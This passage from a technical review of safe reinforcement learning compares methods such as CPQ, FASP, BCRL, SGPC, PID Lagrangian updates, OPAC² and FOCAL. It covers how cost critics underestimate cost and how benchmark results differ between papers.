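Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) stress in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent can't correct its estimates with new data. Suppose a dataset of cautious driving contains no attempts to speed past a hazard. The true cost of doing so is 5, but the network predicts 0.5, and training never corrects this because no batch contains a counterexample. The policy shifts towards speeding, and the targets for earlier states then use 0.5, so the error spreads to the cost estimates for recorded actions.

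The training loss doesn't reveal the critic's error, because the targets contain the same error. MICE's β can't help offline either, because it depends on the measured cost of the current policy. An offline agent could build the memory from recorded violations, but it would have no feedback on how much cost to add.

### Penalising only unfamiliar actions

Xu and colleagues considered simply reversing CQL but rejected it. Their objection is that raising the cost of every action the policy takes also penalises actions that the dataset covers well, where the critic has good evidence. Their algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), raises the estimates only for unfamiliar actions:

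E[(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)²] − α E_ν[Q_c(s, a)]

E_ν averages over unfamiliar actions. To find them, CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a random code and reconstructs the action from it. Familiar actions should produce codes close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ then draws several actions from the policy and penalises those whose codes differ from that distribution by more than a set threshold. If no action exceeds the threshold, CPQ uses the ordinary loss.

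CPQ also adjusts the weight α automatically. It stops raising α once the average estimate for unfamiliar actions exceeds 1.5 times the cost limit, which would be 3.75 for a discounted budget of 2.5. This prevents the estimates from climbing forever. Because the threshold applies to the average, one unfamiliar action could still have an estimate of 0.5 while another has 7. But CPQ draws these actions from its own policy, so if the policy moves towards the action at 0.5, the average falls and α rises again.

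The paper's first theorem states that a large enough α lifts the estimates of all unfamiliar actions above the limit. The proof wrongly assumes that the matrix I − γP has no negative entries, which is true only of its inverse, but a simpler argument still proves the conclusion. If an action is at least 1/ε times as frequent in the penalised distribution as in the data, the penalty raises its estimate by at least α/(2ε), so α only has to exceed 2ε times the largest shortfall. With ε = 0.1 and a shortfall of 2.5, an α of 0.5 is enough.

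A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires every penalised action to appear in the data, even if only rarely, because the formula divides by zero for an action that never appears. In practice the network has to generalise from its penalised samples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how well it does so.

Nor does the penalty stay where CPQ puts it. Suppose the policy takes an unfamiliar action half the time at the next state, and the penalty has raised that action's estimate by 3. The estimate for a familiar action leading there then rises by 0.99 × 0.5 × 3, or about 1.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the critic becomes distorted, and in early experiments it worked poorly with a Lagrange multiplier. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only for a yes-or-no decision. If an action's estimated cost is above the limit, its future reward counts as zero:

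y_r = r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d] · Q_r(s′, a′)

The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the reward estimate with the same filter. Zero is pessimistic because the paper assumes that rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, zero could make a forbidden action look attractive. The filter also makes the level of the cost estimate critical, since an action at 2.4 keeps all its reward and one at 2.6 loses all of it.

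The experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with a cost equal to the torque on the robot's joints and a limit of 30. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and the similar BEAR-Lag. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder flagged some familiar actions as unfamiliar. Torque gives the critic information at every step, so these tasks did not test whether the penalty works when costs are sparse.

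### A minimum cost for unsafe and unfamiliar actions

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, extended the penalty to actions that are familiar but soon lead to harm. Their algorithm, FASP, minimises the usual squared error while keeping the average cost estimate for a set of generated state-action pairs above a minimum:

E[(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)²] − λ_c(E_G[Q_c(s, a)] − minimum)

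E_G averages over the pairs that an autoencoder generates, and λ_c rises while that average is too low. Some pairs resemble the dataset, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones among them. FASP gets unfamiliar pairs by giving the autoencoder inputs beyond the dataset's range and keeping the results that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

The classifier learns from a score for each recorded action. The score is the largest discounted cost over the following steps, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. At the default threshold of 0.5, an action counts as unsafe if it leads to a cost of 1 within about 14 steps. The critic can therefore learn about a collision before bootstrapping has carried the cost back one step at a time.

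FASP draws the penalised actions from the autoencoder, whereas CPQ draws them from its policy. If FASP's policy finds an action whose cost is underestimated and which the autoencoder rarely generates, the average barely changes and λ_c does not adjust. FASP partly makes up for this with a matching penalty that keeps reward estimates low for the same generated pairs.

The table gives average results over nine locomotion and navigation tasks, with three seeds and 20 test episodes. Cost is again expressed as a multiple of the limit. CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as inputs, and FISOR is a diffusion-based method designed to avoid any violations.

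| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 2.70 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.76 | 8.35 |
| CDT | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| FISOR | 0.48 | 0.25 |

FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks and earned nearly as much reward as methods that exceeded it. Its cost was never more than 21% of the limit, so it may have been able to earn more reward. It also stayed within the limit on three driving tasks when Tao and colleagues reduced the training data.

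No experiment removes the cost penalty while keeping the reward penalty, so the contribution of each is unknown. The most informative ablation varies the threshold for calling an action unsafe. Lower thresholds look further ahead and penalise more actions. Each cell gives reward and then cost:

| Threshold | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03; 2.40 | 0.97; 4.50 | 1.21; 2.66 |
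| 0.75 | 1.00; 0.89 | 0.83; 1.13 | 0.89; 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67; 0.02 | 0.86; 0.46 | 0.83; 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62; 0.00 | 0.31; 0.13 | 0.41; 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53; 0.00 | 0.29; 0.03 | 0.00; 0.00 |

With a short lookahead, the policy broke the limit on all three tasks. With the longest lookahead, it was safe on all three but earned no reward on AntVelocity. The best setting differed between tasks. On CarCircle, a threshold of 0.75 met the limit and earned about 50% more reward than the default, but the same threshold was unsafe on the other two tasks. Researchers can find the right value by running the trained policies in a simulator. Someone with only a dataset would have to run them on the real system, which is the risk that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

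### Results across benchmarks

A policy trained with penalties on unfamiliar actions can still break the cost limit, or it can stay within the limit but earn little reward. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, CPQ broke the limit on four of the nine tasks. It stayed within the limit on the other five, but its reward was 0.03 or less on three of them.

The results for CPQ also differ sharply between papers. Guo and colleagues tested it on three of the same tasks with a limit of 10:

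| Task | Reward; cost in Guo and colleagues | Reward; cost in Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01; 0.00 | −1.02; 0.90 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71; 14.70 | 0.29; 0.71 |
| Hopper | 0.57; 0.00 | 0.39; 15.31 |

In both papers, CPQ was safe but useless on Ant. In each paper, it was also safe on one of the other two tasks and about 15 times over the limit on the other, but the safe task differs between the papers. Different limits or settings may explain this, but a single table is still poor evidence of how CPQ will behave on a new problem.

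Guo and colleagues' algorithm performed much better than CPQ in their experiments, even though it penalizes all the policy's actions, which Xu and colleagues advised against. Keeping the policy close to the dataset's behaviour probably limited the damage from inflated estimates.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* reports a larger comparison, covering 38 tasks with three seeds and three cost limits. It includes CCAC, a related actor-critic method that first trains a generative model of the dataset. CCAC was far too cautious on nine driving tasks, where its average cost was only 0.07 of the limit but its reward was −0.06. It was far too risky on 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where its average cost was 3.18 times the limit.

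The paper's own method, BCRL, avoids unfamiliar actions in the target instead of penalising them. Its cost target is c + γV_c(s′), where V_c(s′) is a summary of the critic's estimates for recorded actions at the next state, weighted towards the low ones. No target depends on an action outside the dataset, so the critic doesn't have to extrapolate. The weighting still favours recorded actions whose costs the critic underestimates, but its errors should be smaller for these than for unfamiliar actions.

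On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BCRL's average cost was 0.57 of the limit. Its reward was 0.38, slightly below CCAC's 0.41, but CCAC incurred more than five times as much cost. On the driving tasks, BCRL's average cost was 0.81 of the limit and its reward was 0.69. BCRL also gives the policy a running cost budget, so these results can't be attributed to the change of target alone.

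## Experiments that change something other than the cost critic

If a method reduces violations without changing the cost critic, other faults probably matter too, such as an unstable multiplier or a training run that goes wrong by chance. This evidence is indirect, because the method can also reduce violations by compensating for the critic's errors.

### Guiding the actor towards cheaper actions nearby

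Liu and colleagues suspect that methods like SAC-Lag violate the cost limit for two reasons other than underestimated cost. First, the multiplier λ falls as soon as the policy becomes safe, so maximising reward takes the policy back over the limit. Second, a reward critic trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may be unreliable once the policy is safe. Their algorithm, SGPC, therefore trains the critics as usual but changes the actor and multiplier updates.

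For each state in the batch, the actor proposes an action a. SGPC then considers 16 or 64 small adjustments Δa, including no change at all, and picks the one with the lowest value of:

0.1 ‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − g − d)

Here ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the adjustment, and g is the critic's average offset from measured cost. With a budget of 2.5 and an offset of zero, if the critic estimates the proposed action's cost at 3.1, making no change scores 0.6. An adjustment of size 0.5 that lowers the estimate to 2.4 scores 0.05, so the adjusted action becomes the reference for this state. If the proposed action's estimated cost is already within the budget, making no change scores zero and the guidance switches off.

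The offset mainly determines when the guidance is on. With an offset of −0.8, an action estimated at 2.0 counts as 2.8, which is over the budget. The paper doesn't mention converting the limit of 25 to the critic's discounted scale. Without that conversion, the guidance would switch on only where the critic predicts about ten times the average budget.

Half of the actor's loss is the ordinary SAC-Lag loss. The other half evaluates reward and cost at the reference action and adds a penalty, weighted by a second multiplier μ, on the distance between the actor's action and the reference. μ grows whenever the search finds a better action and, unlike λ, never falls, so the penalty returns at full strength if the policy drifts out of the safe region.

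The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25, and each trained policy ran for 100 evaluation episodes (500 per method). SAC-SGPC, the version built on SAC-Lag, kept its average cost under the limit on every task, with a high of 14.4 on PointButton1. SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four tasks. On three of them it did so by no more than 2.1, but on HalfCheetah its average cost was 195.3. A version built on TD3 also met the limit on every task, although its cost on HalfCheetah was higher than that of plain TD3-Lag (15.6 against 9.9).

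### Why following a flawed critic can help

SGPC may not make exploitation worse, even though it relies on the cost critic more heavily than SAC-Lag does. One reason is that its search compares nearby actions, for which the critic's errors are similar and largely cancel. The critic can then rank the actions correctly even if all its estimates are too low.

The ablations suggest that the pull towards the reference matters most. Each cell gives reward and then cost:

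| Version of SAC-SGPC | Ant | Walker2d | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 2,886; 7.0 | 2,831; 1.5 | 25.6; 12.6 |
| No pull towards the reference | 1,580; 15.5 | 861; 14.0 | 20.5; 20.0 |
| Guided half of the loss only | 2,262; 1.5 | 2,869; 51.3 | 20.2; 13.0 |
| Ordinary half of the loss only | 1,331; 22.1 | 917; 26.4 | 20.5; 22.4 |

The last row is essentially SAC-Lag. Evaluating the critics at a lower-cost action without pulling the actor towards it lost much of the benefit. No ablation removes the offset g or lets μ fall, so nobody knows whether correcting the critic's average error contributes anything.

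Extra caution is another possible explanation, since SAC-SGPC ended up far below the limit. Liu and colleagues also trained both algorithms under tighter limits, which makes it possible to compare them at similar costs:

| Limit | PointGoal1: SAC-Lag | PointGoal1: SAC-SGPC | Walker2d: SAC-Lag | Walker2d: SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6; 21.3 | 25.6; 12.6 | 921; 27.1 | 2,831; 1.5 |
| 15 | 17.5; 11.7 | 19.4; 4.1 | 1,230; 23.4 | 2,790; 1.8 |
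| 5 | 17.6; 5.1 | 18.7; 1.8 | 578; 10.4 | 2,601; 0.1 |

Lowering SAC-Lag's cost limit on Walker2d never brought it close to SAC-SGPC on either measure, so caution alone can't explain the gain. The PointGoal1 results are less clear. SAC-Lag under a limit of 15 had about the same cost as SAC-SGPC under a limit of 25, but a reward of 17.5 instead of 25.6. However, every PointGoal1 reward below 21 has a standard deviation of about 10, which is what would result if one run in five earned almost nothing. If that happened, SAC-Lag's four successful runs under the limit of 15 earned about 22.5, and much of SAC-SGPC's advantage came from not having a failed run.

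Varying the number of candidate adjustments gives a rough test of whether the search exploits the critic's errors. If the candidates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest error would average −0.88 with 16 candidates and −1.62 with 1,024. A search that exploited these errors should therefore become less safe as the number of candidates grows. On PointGoal1, the average costs with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates were 8.0, 12.6, 9.7 and 10.3, with no steady rise. Searching over a range five times wider than the default also did no visible harm.

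These results are reassuring, but they are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. On Hopper, the cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64 and 1.0 with 1,024. Liu and colleagues also used this comparison to choose 64 candidates for navigation, and on PointGoal1 that was the only setting without signs of a failed run. They didn't measure the critic's error at the reference actions, which would have answered the question directly.

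### Two papers, two versions of SAC-Lag

SAC-Lag's average of 195.3 on HalfCheetah is far above the 7.2 that Keswani and colleagues report in the SL-SAC paper. The two papers share seven tasks:

| Task | SAC-Lag in Liu and colleagues | SAC-Lag in Keswani and colleagues | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331; 22.1 | 1,707; 13.7 | 2,886; 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322; 195.3 | 2,777; 7.2 | 2,658; 0.0 |
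| Hopper | 932; 17.1 | 935; 18.6 | 1,121; 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 921; 27.1 | 2,582; 28.2 | 2,831; 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974; 0.5 | 5,142; 0.3 | 6,006; 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6; 21.3 | 15.0; 20.0 | 25.6; 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8; 25.9 | 11.9; 17.3 | 31.8; 13.0 |

Apart from HalfCheetah, the two sets of SAC-Lag costs differ by less than 9. If a single bad run explains the higher HalfCheetah figure, it had a cost of about 974 and a reward of about 10,200, while the other four had an average cost below 1 and rewards of about 1,600. No such run can be hidden in the other paper's average. Even if four of its five runs had incurred no cost at all, the fifth could have averaged at most 36. (The paper gives a standard error of 9.25 across seeds, which must be some other measure of spread, because the standard error of five non-negative averages can't exceed their mean.)

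Chance alone could produce this disagreement. If one SAC-Lag run in five fails on HalfCheetah, five runs will all succeed 33% of the time. The same calculation applies to SAC-SGPC's cost of 0.0 on that task, so the largest improvement in the SGPC paper may be largely due to luck.

A run like this could also happen without an underestimated cost. On HalfCheetah, reward per step is roughly the robot's speed, so the bad run probably moved at about 10, three times the speed limit of 3.21. Slowing down slightly wouldn't reduce the cost, which is the same at any speed above the limit. Even a perfect critic would therefore give the actor almost no gradient to follow, however large λ became. Since λ starts near zero and rises slowly, the policy could have reached such speeds before the penalty had much effect. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report λ or the critic's estimates for individual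 runs.

The signal used to update the multiplier is unlikely to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues ran OmniSafe's implementation, whose multiplier uses measured cost, and Keswani and colleagues took their standard settings from the same library. The results under tighter limits also suggest that the multiplier used measured cost. If the critic drove the multiplier and had a uniform error of −0.8, SAC-Lag's cost would settle at about 33, 23 and 13 under limits of 25, 15 and 5. Its actual costs on PointGoal1 were 21.3, 11.7 and 5.1, which follow the limits closely, with no fixed excess over them.

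By contrast, the critic-driven SAC-Lag of Yang and colleagues averaged a cost of 40.4 on PointGoal, where the limit was 25. Different code and an older version of the benchmark may account for some of the difference. But a higher cost is what we would expect if a biased critic causes lasting violations mainly by distorting the multiplier's updates.

The rewards in the table differ more between the two papers than the costs do. SAC-Lag earned 921 on Walker2d in one paper and 2,582 in the other, at almost the same cost. SAC-SGPC's reward of 2,831 is three times the first figure but only 10% above the second. On CarGoal1, Liu and colleagues may have obtained a higher reward because they trained for longer. They used three million steps for navigation, while Keswani and colleagues report training times for one million. Longer training doesn't explain the difference on Walker2d, where Liu and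 colleagues trained for only one million steps.

### Is oscillation the main fault?

A policy can repeatedly break its limit even if every cost estimate is exact. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this to the multiplier's update. Let x stand for the policy's parameters and g for its cost minus the limit. The policy moves to increase reward and reduce λg, while λ changes at a rate ηg. Combining the two rules gives:

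x″ + A x′ + η g ∇g = 0

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, supplies the friction. With too little friction, the cost oscillates around the limit, and the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

Control engineers call a rule that responds only to accumulated error integral control. PID control also uses the current error g and its latest change Δg:

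λ = max(0, K_I Σg + K_P g + K_D Δg)

Each of the three constants sets the strength of one response. Suppose K_I is 0.01, K_P is 0.1 and K_D is zero, the limit is 25, and earlier violations add up to 100. If the cost then falls from 45 to 35, 25 and 15 over four updates, integral control alone gives multipliers of 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.2. Adding the proportional term gives 3.2, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.2. The penalty then starts strong and has almost gone by the time the cost is well below the limit, so the policy is less likely to overshoot. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction in the direction that changes cost, much as the augmented Lagrangian does in CAL.

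PID control can't correct a biased cost signal. If the signal comes from a critic that underestimates cost by 0.8, the policy still settles at a true discounted cost of 3.3, though it may reach that level more smoothly.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. With the ordinary multiplier update, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training on DoggoButton1, a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. This is strong evidence that the multiplier can cause violations by itself, at least during training.

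Off-policy results are much less consistent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SAC with a PID multiplier had a lower final cost than SAC-Lag on four of eight tasks and a higher one on the other four. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, its final cost was lower on six of ten tasks. It did clearly worse on Hopper in both papers, where its cost averaged 34.1 against 17.1 for SAC-Lag in the first and 48.5 against 18.6 in the second. It was also worse on PointGoal1 in both.

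Damping oscillation with PID control did not reliably help off-policy methods, which suggests that oscillation is not their main fault. But the comparisons may understate its benefit, because the default constants may suit some tasks badly and tests of the final policy miss any violations that PID control prevented earlier in training.

Even the on-policy evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) added a PID multiplier and an ordinary one to TRPO, another on-policy algorithm, and found no significant difference between them despite considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, the PID version had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile episode cost (83 against 64).

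### When reward and cost share one critic

Using a single critic can reverse the usual error. When Markowitz and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 this way, both algorithms often put too much weight on avoiding cost. They attribute this to off-policy agents overfitting to early experience and so favouring behaviour that is achievable early in training. For example, a robot can hit few obstacles by hardly moving, long before it has learned to reach a goal.

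To see whether early priorities mattered, the paper that introduced OPAC² measured how much each agent's cost changed relative to its reward over the first 200,000 steps. SAC and TD3 matched OPAC²'s total reward only when their early balance between cost and reward was similar to its own. This is a correlation across tasks and penalties, so it can't prove that the early imbalance caused the poor results.

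One remedy is to reinitialise the actor and critics every 200,000 steps but keep the replay buffer. The new critics learn from all the data at once, including any collisions that the old policy's mistakes led to. These resets reduced SAC's and TD3's errors on held-out transitions, and in many cases the agents learned well only with resets. But each new policy has to learn to avoid hazards again, and Markowitz and colleagues accept that resets may be unsuitable where the total cost of training matters.

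The other remedy, OPAC², changes the policy update. Instead of following the critic's slope as SAC does, OPAC² samples an action and makes it more or less likely according to its advantage over the policy's average in that state. In the constrained version, C-OPAC², the advantage is:

(Q_r − V_r) − λ(Q_c − V_c)

V_r and V_c are the learned average reward and cost for the state. If an action's reward is 1 above average, its cost is 0.8 above average and λ is 2, its advantage is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the policy becomes less likely to choose that action.

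OPAC² never computes the critic's slope, but its policy can still exploit the critic's errors. For the same policy and a smooth critic, its update points in the same direction on average as one that uses the slope, apart from the entropy terms and the scaling of the advantages. Its benefit must therefore come from something other than avoiding the slope. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the separate state averages weaken the feedback between policy and critic, and that noisier updates keep the policy from settling too early on a solution that neglects cost or reward.

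In the constrained experiments, every algorithm had separate critics for reward and cost. The target was half the cost that a TRPO agent incurred when it ignored cost. SAC, TD3 and C-OPAC² all reached the target, and C-OPAC² earned the most reward in every environment. Adding a second cost critic to SAC and TD3 raised their rewards and left their costs much the same. This result is expected if an algorithm updates its multiplier from measured cost, as C-OPAC² does, because the critic's errors then lower the reward instead of raising the average cost.

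### Reducing the influence of critic errors on fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, no new data will correct the critic's estimates, so how an agent turns them into a policy matters more. A common method is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and weights each one by exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage. A smaller τ favours high advantages more strongly.

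Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, analyse how errors affect this weight. If the error in the advantage is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the variance of an AWR update is proportional to:

exp(σ²/τ²) × (exp(σ²/τ²) − 1)

This equals 4.7 when σ = τ and about 2,900 when σ = 2τ, so doubling the error multiplies the variance by more than 600. The errors also bias the average update, which is 65% too large at σ = τ.

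The paper's own algorithm, FOCAL, follows the critic's gradient instead, with a penalty that keeps the action close to the recorded one. The theorem's upper bound on the variance of its update is proportional to σ², so doubling the error quadruples the bound. Another bound, for the systematic part of the error, depends only on how much the average error differs between the actions the actor might take, so an error that is the same for all of them has no effect.

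The theorem covers AWR without the upper limit on weights used in practical versions. It also offers little insight into exploitation, because it takes the critic's errors as given and leaves out the policy's search for them. AWR has an advantage over FOCAL in limiting exploitation, since it can only reweight recorded actions, while FOCAL can follow an incorrect slope in the critic a short way outside the data.

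FOCAL's harm critic estimates the worst single future violation instead of the total cost. The actor learns from the reward critic when the harm critic classifies both the state and the recorded action as safe, and from the harm critic when it classifies both as unsafe. Training skips transitions where the two classifications differ, and the algorithm needs no multiplier.

Averaged over three training runs per task, FOCAL's cost was within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. When the researchers replaced its update with AWR, keeping the usual cap on the weights, the cost varied more and exceeded the limit at several points during training on both tasks they tried. But FISOR, which also uses weighted regression, met the limit on all 26 tasks, so sensitivity to critic error doesn't necessarily cause violations. FOCAL's clearest gain over FISOR was higher reward on two of the three groups of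 tasks.

To choose an action, FOCAL generates 16 candidates, discards those that the harm critic rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. This selects for dangerous actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. On the three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had rated the chosen action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation in the same episode. Some of those actions may have been harmless, and a later mistake may have caused the violation. On Hopper, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 16 lowered the cost from 40% of the limit to zero, so the filter reduced danger overall on that task.

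BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, goes further in separating the cost critic from the policy. Its critic estimates the lowest cost that any policy could achieve after an action, so the estimate doesn't depend on the reward-maximising policy. The agent may take an action only if this estimate is within its remaining budget. In a deterministic environment, the simplest rule for updating a budget δ after a step with cost c is (δ − c)/γ. For example, a step with cost 1 reduces a budget of 2.5 to about 1.5.

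An underestimate can still let a dangerous action through. If the lowest achievable cost after an action is 3.0 but the critic estimates 2.2, the action is allowed under a budget of 2.5, and the policy may choose it for its reward. Once the agent incurs the cost, its remaining budget shrinks, which rules out more later actions. Subtracting measured cost from the budget can therefore limit the damage within the same episode, without further training, as long as a safe action is still available.
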